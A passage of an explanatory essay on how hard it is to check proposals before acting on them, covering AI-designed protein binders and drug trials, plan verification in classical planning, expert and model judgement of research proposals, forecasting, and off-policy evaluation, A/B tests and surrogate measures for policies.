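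A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. Hit rates are hard to compare across targets, since Claude's ranged from 0 to 72 out of 90. The targets that Anthropic and OpenAI both used are more informative. OpenAI found 8 binders for VEGF-A and 3 for the immune receptor IL-7Rα, while Claude, working with specialised programs, found 54 and 49, each from 90 designs. The companies' laboratories may have counted binders differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

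OpenAI's models did far better when they started from something that already worked. They redesigned the binding loops of six small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. Artifacts that closely resemble known ones are easier to check but less novel.

### What a binding test leaves open

A drug also has to avoid binding to other proteins. Human genes encode about 20,000 proteins, but the firm that tested Claude's designs checked for binding to only one unrelated protein, and only for some of the targets.

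Testing designs against more targets reveals many unintended matches. NVIDIA and its partners tested around a million candidates from one specialised method against 133 targets. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* reports an experiment that paired the designs with each of 127 targets. The researchers found binders for 115 of the intended targets. They also found that all 127 targets were bound by designs made for a different target.

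Even a binder that sticks only to its target may have no useful effect there. Shanehsazzadeh tested none of Claude's designs for activity, and names this as the study's chief limitation. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* covers a competition that did test function. Doctors treat some blood cancers by fitting a patient's own T cells, a type of immune cell, with an artificial receptor that recognises the cancer. For the competition, teams from 42 countries submitted binders for CD20, a protein found on many of these cancers. The organisers built the binders into T cells, pooled the cells, and looked for designs whose cells multiplied specifically in response to CD20. They found 707, about 6%, and individual teams' success rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%. They then tested the best designs one at a time to see whether the T cells killed their targets.

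A dish of cells has no liver or immune system, so developers go on to test drugs in animals. These tests are generally informative only if the drug binds the animal's version of the target. Of Claude's binders, 154 of the 179 with a usable test bound the monkey version, and 130 of 233 bound the mouse version. For PD-L1, a common target of cancer drugs, only 2 of 36 bound the mouse version. Shanehsazzadeh tried to predict which binders would bind the mouse version by counting the differences between the human and mouse proteins at the modelled binding site, but the count did not help. A developer can design a separate binder for mice, but then the mice and the patients receive different binders.

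### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 had passed animal testing. It was an antibody that switched on T cells through a protein called CD28, and the German company TeGenero hoped to use it to treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. It bound monkey CD28 about as well as human CD28, and monkeys that received up to 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks suffered no serious harm.

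On 13 March 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a five-hundredth of that dose. Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart, too soon to see how one man reacted before dosing the next. Within about 90 minutes, the men's T cells had begun to release large amounts of inflammatory signals, and all six went into intensive care with failing organs. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

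Later research at a British government laboratory traced the difference to a type of T cell that carries CD28 in humans but loses it in the monkeys used for safety tests. The antibody bound the same protein in both species, but the cells that caused the damage in people could not respond in monkeys. Tests on human blood cells had also failed to reveal the danger because the antibody was added in solution. The reaction appears only when the antibody is attached to a surface, roughly as it is in the body on other cells.

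Both checks worked as intended, but the inference from monkeys to people was wrong, and nobody could test it except by giving the drug to a person. Regulators responded by advising much lower first doses and a wait after dosing the first volunteer. These precautions reduce the harm a human trial can do but make it slower.

A protein designed on a computer has since run into a milder version of the same problem. In 2019 researchers at the University of Washington published Neo-2/15, which imitates an immune signal used against cancer. It shrank tumours in mice, and the researchers detected no immune reaction against it. The company Neoleukin took a version into human trials, where patients developed antibodies against the drug, and ended its development in 2022. The protein did what its designers specified, but their specification could not include a reliable test of whether the human immune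 system would tolerate it.

### How many candidates survive human trials

Drugs that enter human trials have already passed the laboratory and animal checks, and most of them still fail. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade body, followed thousands of drug programmes from 2011 to 2020:

| Stage | Share of candidates that go on |
|---|---|
| Phase I, mostly safety in a small group | 52.0% |
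| Phase II, first real test of whether the drug works | 28.9% |
| Phase III, large trials | 57.8% |
| Regulator's review | 90.6% |

Multiplied together, these rates give 7.9%, or about one approval for every 13 candidates that enter trials, and the successful ones took 10.5 years on average. Companies drop some drugs for commercial reasons, so not every failure means that earlier checks wrongly passed a drug. But the success rate is lowest at the stage that first tests whether the drug helps patients, which cell and animal tests were supposed to predict. Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated in 2020 that bringing a new drug to market cost a median of about $1 billion, including failures and the cost of capital.

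Drugs that AI helped discover have so far done better than other drugs in Phase I trials. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted trials completed by the end of 2023 and found that 21 of 24 such drugs had succeeded in Phase I, and 4 of 10 in Phase II. If those rates held and success rates in later stages stayed the same, about 18% of candidates would reach approval, more than double the current rate, though most would still fail. Ten Phase II trials are too few to show that AI has improved the odds of a drug working. The count also included old drugs that AI had matched to new diseases, so it is weak evidence about proteins designed from scratch.

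Approval doesn't rule out rare harm, just as passing random tests doesn't rule out rare software bugs. If none of 3,000 trial patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. At that rate, a drug taken by a million people would harm about a thousand of them.

### Are the checks getting cheaper?

Early checks now take less work for each binder found, mostly because design methods have improved. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that success rates for older methods were generally below 1%, and below 0.01% for some targets. At a success rate of 0.01%, a laboratory has to test about 10,000 designs to find one binder. At Claude's 27%, it has to test about four.

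Better measurement also makes designs easier to check. The CD20 competition screened 12,000 designs for function in a pool, which took far less work than testing them one by one would have. The data showed which features were associated with success, and filtering by those features would have nearly doubled the hit rate. Each round of testing can improve the computed check for the next, at least for similar designs.

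The TGN1412 case gives some reason for optimism. Once scientists knew what to look for, they could reproduce the dangerous reaction using human blood cells and the antibody dried onto plastic. This test costs far less than a monkey study and, for this drug, was more accurate. Developers now have such tests for antibodies that activate T cells, but they learned which test to run only after the reaction in the six men in London. A new kind of molecule may fail in a way for which nobody has yet developed an inexpensive test.

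So far, the supply of ideas seems to be growing faster than the capacity to test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. In the survey, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that around 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Hall cautions that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

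The survey covers science as a whole, and a growing backlog doesn't show that tests have become more expensive. The backlog would grow even if every test became cheaper, as long as ideas arrived faster than scientists could test them. An open-ended system can always propose more designs, so someone has to decide which ones to test, and will probably use the computed scores to decide.

Automation could speed up some kinds of testing more than others. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds AI research systems, told Hall that automated laboratories can handle only a limited range of experiments, "mostly some chemistry experiments", and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories are also expensive. Robots would speed up the binding tests, which already take only weeks, but would do little for a trial like Neoleukin's, where the patients' immune systems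 needed time to react to the drug.

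## Can a long-term plan or research proposal be judged before it is carried out?

Drug developers need long trials partly because nobody has a good enough model of the human body to run the trial on a computer. For some plans, a complete model of the world exists, and a computer can simulate the plan to check whether it reaches the goal. Most long-term plans and research proposals have no such model, so people have to judge them by reading and arguing, or wait for the results.

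### Plans in a fully described world

Classical planning is the branch of AI that studies plans in a world where nothing unexpected happens. A planning problem consists of the facts that hold at the start, the goal, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which change the facts. For example, a delivery robot can pick up a parcel only if both are in the same room, and afterwards the robot is holding the parcel.

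To check a plan, a computer starts from the initial facts and goes through the actions in order. It confirms that each action's preconditions hold, updates the facts, and then checks whether the final facts meet the goal. A plan with 500 actions takes 500 updates. Finding a plan is much harder in general. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that it is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP. The premise that checking is easier than producing therefore holds about as well for planning as for 3-SAT, provided the plan is short enough to go through. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 64 discs has about 1.8 × 10^19 moves, which would take a computer 585 years to check at a billion moves a second.

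Checking gets harder when a plan also has to follow approved procedures. In hierarchical planning, the model includes large tasks, such as "deliver the parcel", and methods for breaking each one into smaller tasks until only actions remain. A plan is valid only if the permitted methods could have produced it. A checker who receives just the list of actions has to work out which task each belongs to, and the steps of several tasks may be interleaved. Gregor Behnke, Daniel Höller and Susanne Biundo proved in 2015 that this checking problem is NP-complete.

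If the producer of a hierarchical plan also supplies the breakdown into tasks, the checker can use it to confirm the plan quickly. Without the breakdown, checking is no longer easy, but producing a plan is still much harder, because Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau showed in the 1990s that no program can decide for every hierarchical problem whether a valid plan exists.

Uncertain outcomes make a plan hard to check for a different reason. If each action can turn out in two ways, the plan needs an instruction for every possible sequence of results, and 30 actions allow about a billion sequences. Calculating the exact chance of success is similar to counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. A checker can estimate that chance by running random simulations of the plan. 10,000 runs give an estimate to within about one percentage point, but they would probably miss a disaster that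 happens once in a million runs.

Hidden information can also make a plan hard to check. If the planner doesn't know 40 yes-or-no facts about the starting point and can't learn them along the way, the plan has to work from about a trillion possible starting points. There may be no short proof that it does, just as there may be no short proof that a program works on every input.

### When the model may be wrong

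These checks establish only that the plan works in the model. If the model still shows a bridge as open after it closed last week, the robot's plan passes the check and the robot gets stuck. Engineers can correct a warehouse model after each such failure. But the model behind a twenty-year research programme consists mostly of somebody's beliefs about how nature, rivals and funders will behave, and the programme may run only once.

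Small errors in such beliefs compound over a long plan. If a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each independently has a 95% chance of success, the whole plan has a 36% chance. If each step's chance is 90% instead, the plan's chance is only 12%. Few reviewers could tell 90% from 95% for a step nobody has tried. Real planners revise their plans when a step fails, which improves the odds, but then the reviewer also has to judge how well they will revise.

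### Three kinds of research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered how people could judge research by AI systems in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), an essay about using AI to work out how to make AI safe. He divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it:

- Some research aims to improve a number, such as a score for how well a language model predicts internet text.
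- Normal science, such as biology or physics, raises vaguer questions about whether an experiment was well conducted and what its results mean. Further experiments and mathematics help to settle them.
- Conceptual research includes philosophy, futurism and overall strategies for AI safety. People think about it and argue, but no result arrives to tell them who was right.

Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly strong record of evaluating normal science but a weak record of evaluating conceptual research. He is therefore more hopeful about automating experimental safety research than conceptual safety research.

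His division depends on what evidence is available when people have to decide. He counts research as conceptual to the extent that no test can inform the evaluation in time, so a proposal for an ordinary experiment also counts as conceptual until somebody runs the experiment. If he is right, experts should find such proposals hard to judge even in fields where they judge results well.

The evidence on improving a number fits his view. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable alignment failures, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve the results. Nobody needed to judge a proposal in advance, because the agents could try it and read the score. People still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, as frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing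 AISafetyResearchBench*, and they have no score for that decision.

Models also do well when they can run experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. To reach the same score, the best human expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But Sherburn had chosen the problems, and a model could learn from a poor experiment and try another.

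### Do experts agree about proposals?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how researchers judge proposals without running the proposed experiments. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for experimental AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

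Baig and colleagues measured agreement by checking whether the proposal one researcher preferred was also preferred by the two researchers in the other discussion pair. They agreed 53% of the time before the discussions, barely above chance, and 49% overall afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only when the researcher reported strong confidence in a judgement made after discussion.

The disagreement among these researchers counts somewhat against Carlsmith's optimism about normal science. He lists "What would be a productive new experiment to try?" among the questions that scientists routinely ask, and these researchers could hardly agree on the answer. They had only about six minutes for each proposal before the discussion, so more time might have helped. Some of their disagreements came from misreading, but others were about whether a technique would work, which an experiment could have settled.

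The benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%, and the weakest about 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so most of the models did no better than chance. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The small number of pairs also makes it hard to rank the models.

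Part of the gap comes from the benchmark's design, because the human scorers had a discussion before giving their scores and the models didn't. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions.

TASTE measures agreement with experts on proposals that nobody carried out, so a low score could mean that a model judges research badly or that its judgments differ from those of ten particular people. The strong results in *TasteVal* are a reason to take the second possibility seriously, though a model could also be good at learning from experiments and bad at judging a proposal without experimental results.

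### Sound and unsound designs

Judging which proposal is better may be too much to ask of a checker. A more modest check is whether the proposed experiments could test the hypothesis at all. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 proposals built for this purpose from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Each proposal keeps the paper's hypothesis and experimental plan but leaves out the results. Ho and colleagues used the soundness scores that conference reviewers had given the papers to label 641 proposals sound and 458 unsound, excluding papers with middling scores or large disagreements.

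Twelve models then judged the proposals. Under ordinary instructions, they accepted an average of 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. When told to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, they accepted only 36.2% of the sound proposals and 19.9% of the unsound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal under these stricter instructions.

These averages imply that the models would be a weak filter. Sound proposals made up 58% of the benchmark and would make up about 63% of the proposals that passed under ordinary instructions and 72% under strict ones. The tested models are several months old, and GPT-5.4 did noticeably better than average under ordinary instructions, so current models may do better.

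The labels came from conference reviewers who had read the full papers, so a weakness that appeared only in the results could have lowered a proposal's soundness score. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still accepted 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

The percentages in the paper imply that the researchers and the conference reviewers agreed on about 80% of the 327 proposals, compared with about 56% expected by chance. This suggests that people can often recognise an unsound design before anyone runs it. Models can recognise gross errors too. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's acceptance rate fell from 77% to 1%.

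Some of the work that Carlsmith says people can judge only by thinking is therefore fairly easy to judge. A reader can tell that an experiment measures the wrong thing without seeing any results. But a sound experiment can still test an idea that turns out to be false or useless, and the soundness labels don't cover that.

### Journal editors and research pitches

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, took 120 recent management articles, 30 from each of four journal tiers, and reduced each one to a short pitch containing the research question and the theory behind it. They then asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members, whose job includes deciding which research deserves attention, to guess the tier.

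The editors were right 36.2% of the time, where chance would give 25%. A majority vote among editors who rated the same pitch was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties. A panel of 174 junior researchers did almost as well by majority vote, at 40.8%. The editors' seniority, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict who was right.

Eleven leading AI models averaged 31.1%, but a small model that Gong and colleagues had trained on 4,479 earlier pitches and their journal tiers reached 59.2%. The editors must therefore not have used all the information in the pitches about where a paper will appear.

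The outcome used here, publication in a particular journal, is a real event but a poor measure of whether an idea was good. The journals had judged complete papers, including methods and results that the editors in the study never saw. The trained model may also have learned what was fashionable in the field. A version trained only on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, while the same type of model scored 58.3% after training on newer articles. Relying on fashion would be a particular weakness in vetting an open-ended system, whose proposals should look less and less like the old ones.

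### Ratings before and after the work

The most direct test is to rate ideas, carry them out, and rate them again. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with 43 ideas about language models, 19 written by human experts and 24 by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One group of reviewers scored the ideas alone. Si and colleagues then assigned each idea at random to a researcher with a suitable background. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a short paper about it. Another group of reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

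| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher on every measure before the projects were carried out, but lower on all of them afterwards, although with only 43 projects the final differences could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the other ideas' scores, and that difference was statistically significant. For individual ideas, the scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases, so a high early rating was a poor predictor of how a project would turn out.

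The average human idea kept most of its score, so the early reviewers were not too generous to every idea. They may have been more easily misled by the AI ideas. The AI system had generated thousands of candidates and used a language model to rank them, which favours ideas that look good as proposals. The human experts had done much less to optimise their ideas to pass review.

The final scores are closer to an outcome than anything TASTE or SoundnessBench measures, because the reviewers had seen what happened when somebody tried the idea. They are still opinions, and a three-month project can fail for reasons unrelated to the idea. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of AI ideas today. It is better evidence about the reviewers, who needed only about 50 minutes to judge a finished project that had taken somebody 103 hours to produce.

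### Forecasting as a check

Another way to check a plan is to turn it into questions with dates, such as "Will the prototype run for 100 hours by next June?", and ask good forecasters for probabilities. This produces a record of each forecaster's reliability, which is often measured with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the score is (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

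Forecasts are usually less accurate for more distant dates. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a five-day weather forecast is right about 90% of the time, and one for ten days or more only about half the time. In 2023, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported on political forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted which countries would get nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but specialists in national borders did not predict border changes better than generalists. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where expertise had not helped with shorter forecasts. Some slow-moving matters can therefore be predicted decades ahead, but it is hard to know in advance which ones.

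AI systems can make such forecasts too. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI bots with professional forecasters, mostly on questions that resolve within months. A planner can use bots to forecast the next few months of a plan cheaply, and can repeat the forecasts as the plan proceeds.

Doing well in these tournaments would not show that a bot could judge the later years of a long plan. A similar record for twenty-year questions would take twenty years to build. Researchers could shorten the wait by training a model only on text from before a past date and asking it what happened next, but they would have to be sure that the training data contained no later information.

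Research forecasts can be checked sooner if they predict how other researchers will respond. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models an archive of older papers and asked them to predict later citations and conference awards. The best of 11 models chose the correct award tier, out of four, for about 34% of 122 new papers. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that citations and awards are imperfect measures of an idea's quality because they also depend on a paper's visibility.

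An organisation that compares ten plans and adopts only one does not learn whether the forecasts for the other nine were right. Finding out would take another method, such as a trial that runs several of the plans side by side.

### A failed project with 100 workers

An organisation may learn little about what went wrong with a plan even after carrying it out. John Wentworth gives an example in the discussion of his post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). A company has 100 workers building an expensive product that it can launch only once, and the product works only if every worker does their part correctly. If the product launches and fails, a worker who built one of its connectors doesn't know, even in hindsight, whether the connector was good.

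The failure is only weak evidence that the connector was faulty. Suppose each of the 100 workers independently has a 1% chance of making a mistake, and any mistake makes the product fail. The product then has about a 37% chance of working. After a failure, the chance that the connector was faulty rises only from 1% to about 1.6%. A success would have shown that none of the workers had made a mistake.

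The same arithmetic applies to a plan that rests on 100 assumptions. When it fails, the planners learn that at least one assumption was wrong, but almost nothing about any particular one. They could test each part beforehand if they knew what it had to do, but those tests would miss faults in how the parts fit together.

After a failure, investigators can sometimes find the cause, at considerable expense. A US presidential commission took about four months to trace the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger to a failed seal in a booster rocket, using launch film and wreckage from the sea floor. This is consistent with Wentworth's claim that isolating the fault would itself be a large and expensive project. Finding the failed seal didn't show that the rest of the shuttle was sound.

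## How can a policy be checked when its effects appear only after deployment?

A policy is a rule that takes in what has happened so far and returns the next action. Because it is used repeatedly, it gives many more results to learn from than a product that a company can launch only once. A hospital follows a policy when it adjusts a patient's dose each morning, and a government follows one when it decides who gets a benefit. A chatbot is also a policy, since its model produces a reply to every message.

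A policy may take only a minute to read, but its value is the total benefit it brings over time, which depends on how patients, claimants or users respond. Before a new policy starts, a checker usually has only the records of the old one. The safest check would be working out from those records how the new policy would have performed.

### Estimating a new policy's value from old records

Researchers call this problem off-policy evaluation. Jiang and Li (2015) explain in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that running a policy just to see how well it does can be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal. A simulation would avoid these problems, but in medicine, education and online services the environment includes people, and Jiang and Xie (2025) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that people are hard to simulate accurately.

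The basic method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to records that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. Suppose a record covers H steps. At step t the situation was sₜ and the old policy took action aₜ, and the total benefit over all the steps was G. Write π₀(a | s) for the probability that the old policy takes action a in situation s, and π(a | s) for the same probability under the new policy. The record contributes

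[π(a₁ | s₁) / π₀(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_H | s_H) / π₀(a_H | s_H)] × G,

and the estimate is the average of these contributions over all the records. It is correct on average, provided the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might take.

A clinic might have chosen between treatments A and B by tossing a coin at each of three visits, while the new policy always gives A. A patient who got A all three times then has a weight of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and every other patient has a weight of zero. About one patient in eight got A every time, so the weights average about 1. With 800 records, the estimate uses the outcomes of about 100 patients.

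With 20 visits, the weight of a matching record rises to 2^20, or 1,048,576, and only about one record in a million matches. A clinic with 1,048,576 records would have a 37% chance of finding no match, and would then estimate the new policy's value as zero. It would need about 105 million records to get about 100 matching patients.

The number of records needed depends on how much the two policies differ. If the new policy is never more than C times as likely as the old one to take any action, Jiang and Xie's bound on the number of records needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to C^H. For the clinic, C is 2. If C were 1.05, C^20 would be only about 2.7. Old records are therefore a good check on small adjustments but a poor one on the unfamiliar policies that an open-ended system is likely to propose. If the old policy never took some action, nobody can learn what that action does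 from any number of records without assuming that it works like another action.

A common variant of the formula steadies the estimate by dividing by the total of the weights. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) proves that this variant can still need on the order of 2^H records to reduce its error by a constant factor. The paper also shows that the number falls sharply if both policies choose among the same fixed blocks of actions. If each choice at the clinic committed the patient to the same treatment for five visits, 20 visits would involve only four choices, and one record in 16 would match.

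### When fewer records are enough

Importance sampling can also waste information. If the benefit of treatment A at one visit doesn't depend on earlier treatments, the clinic doesn't need patients who got A at all 20 visits. Among 1,000 records, about 500 show what A did at any given visit, so the clinic can average the results for each visit and add up the averages.

This shortcut relies on a version of the Markov assumption, that the current state includes everything about the past that affects the future. The records then have to cover the combinations of state and action that the new policy would reach, but they don't have to contain its whole sequence of actions. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) uses this to weight the states that a policy visits instead of whole records, which keeps the weights from exploding.

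The assumption fails if patients gradually become resistant to A and the records don't show it. Jiang and Li recommend caution about relying on it in a check, because every assumption made in evaluating a policy makes the result less credible. Their method starts with a model of how the world responds and uses importance sampling to correct the model's errors. A good model keeps the corrections small, which reduces the random error, and a bad one doesn't bias the result. But even a perfect model leaves some random error, and the importance-sampling weights can still make it very large over many steps.

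The Markov assumption isn't always enough either. When there are too many states to study separately, researchers describe each one by a list of features. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) considers a favourable case with d features and H steps, where the value of every policy is a weighted sum of the features and the records cover all the features as evenly as possible. It proves that any method may still need on the order of (d/2)^H records, because errors about later steps carry over into the estimates for earlier ones and grow at each step. With 20 features and 10 steps, that is about ten billion records. Fewer are needed if the new policy visits much the same situations as the old one, or if the features satisfy stronger conditions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a related limit for problems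 with only three steps, where the number of records needed can grow with the cube root of the number of states.

Hidden information makes evaluation harder still. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) describes a vehicle on a track with two lanes that look identical to the observer. At each step, the vehicle either holds course or goes through a gate that puts it in a particular lane. It is more likely to earn a reward if it finishes in one lane than in the other. The only unknown is which lane it enters if it holds course on the first move.

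The new policy always holds course, so its value depends entirely on that unknown. The old policy often used gates, and a single gate erases the effect of the first move. The records include plenty of vehicles in both lanes, but over 24 steps only about one record in 22,000 has no gate. Jajoo proves that the best possible method needs 143,982 records to be right 90% of the time over 24 steps, compared with 43 over four steps. If the checker can run the new policy itself, seven runs are enough at either length.

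These lower bounds describe the worst cases. Many real problems are easier, but it is hard for a checker to find out which kind it has. Amortila (2026) notes in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* that even in a standard simplified setting, researchers have been unsure which measure of the records' coverage is right.

People may also change their behaviour in response to a new policy. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about economic policy in 1976. If a lender starts approving everyone who has held the same job for two years, some applicants will stay in jobs they would otherwise have left, and the old records won't show how reliably those applicants repay.

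### How well people predict which changes will work

If old records can't show a policy's value, people could judge it from experience. Technology companies' many A/B tests provide good evidence of how reliable such judgement is. In an A/B test, a website shows its current version to one random group of users and a new version to another, then compares a target measure such as purchases. Companies usually test an idea only after somebody has judged it worth building, so the share of tests that succeed shows how often that judgement was right.

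Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected these rates:

| Where the tests ran | Ideas that succeeded | Apparent successes that would be false |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% |

The last column is calculated for a test that passes 80% of real improvements and 2.5% of useless ideas. As with other artifacts, a larger share of the accepted ideas is useless when good ideas are rare.

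Kohavi and colleagues treat the success rates as rough, because companies count success differently. Kohavi (2012), for example, quotes a book's count of about 12,000 experiments at Google in 2009, of which about 10% led to business changes, but a company can have other reasons for not making a change that tested well. Low rates also don't prove that the staff have poor judgement, because Bing had already had years of improvements, and a company that can test ideas easily has good reason to try ones that are unlikely to work. But a company that launched every idea its staff considered worth building would mostly launch changes that don't help.

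A/B tests also need a lot of people. Suppose 3.7% of visitors buy something and a new page raises that rate by a tenth, to about 4.1%. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that a test needs 41,642 visitors for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an improvement half as large would take four times as many. Tests of this size are easy for a search engine but impossible for a hospital with 200 patients.

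Governments have run similar tests of nudges. A nudge, such as a reminder letter, changes how people see a choice without removing options or changing the incentives much. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the complete records of two organisations that test nudges for American government agencies. Across 126 trials with over 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In 26 trials from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points.

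The academic trials were much smaller, with a median of 484 people receiving each nudge, compared with 10,006 in the government trials. A small trial gives a statistically significant result only if the measured effect is large, and trials without significant results often go unpublished. In the 2022 version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap in measured effects to this selective publication. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges, since academics more often used face-to-face contact while the government organisations relied on letters and emails. An official who read only the journals would therefore have greatly overestimated how well nudges work, even if every published trial was honest.

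DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the average effect in the government trials. The median forecast was 4 points, but the median among people who worked on nudges for a living was 1.95, much closer to the truth. Experience with many similar policies evidently helps. When an open-ended system produces a new kind of policy, forecasters lose this advantage because nobody has seen the results of similar ones.

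### Surrogate measures for long-term effects

A field test measures only what happens while it runs. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) quotes a discussion among technology companies in which the top concern was that most experiments last two weeks or less, while the companies care about long-term effects. Policymakers face longer delays. A school has to decide now whether to change its class sizes, though the change may affect what pupils earn decades later.

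The surrogate index uses a policy's early results to predict its long-term effect. Suppose a trial shows that smaller classes raise test scores by 4 points. Older records of people outside the trial show that each extra point is associated with $300 more in yearly earnings at age 30. Multiplying the two gives an estimated effect of $1,200 a year. When there are several early measures, a statistical model combines them into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

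Athey and colleagues show that the answer is correct if three conditions hold:

- The comparison in the trial is fair, as it is when the researchers assign people at random.
- The policy affects the long-term outcome only through the early measures.
- The early measures predict the long-term outcome in the same way for people in the trial as for people in the older records.

The second condition, called surrogacy, is the hardest to defend. Smaller classes might also teach children to concentrate or cooperate, which could raise their earnings without affecting test scores. The trial has no earnings data yet, and the older records don't cover the new policy, so researchers can't use the two datasets to test whether surrogacy holds.

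Researchers can test a method for predicting long-term effects from early results by trying it on a policy whose later results are already known. Athey and colleagues did this with a job-training programme in California. They set aside the later results from Riverside and used data from three other places to link early employment, earnings and welfare receipt with later employment. From six quarters of early results, they predicted the programme's effect over nine years fairly accurately. They suggest building a library of surrogates (early outcomes used to predict later ones) that have worked for particular kinds of policy. The library would help with the next job-training programme, but it would have no entry for a new kind of policy.

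Long-term effects are harder to estimate when a policy stays in force. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) notes that earlier work used surrogates to estimate the long-term effects of short-term treatments. Results collected soon after a training course ends can reflect the whole course, but two weeks of results from an ongoing rule that decides which news people see each day cover only the first two weeks of exposure.

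### The CAST trial

A surrogate can predict an outcome very well and still mislead people about a treatment. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that doctors treated these beats because they reasoned that the beats could turn into a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm, so a drug that suppressed them should save lives. Several drugs did suppress the beats, which a doctor could confirm with a portable heart monitor.

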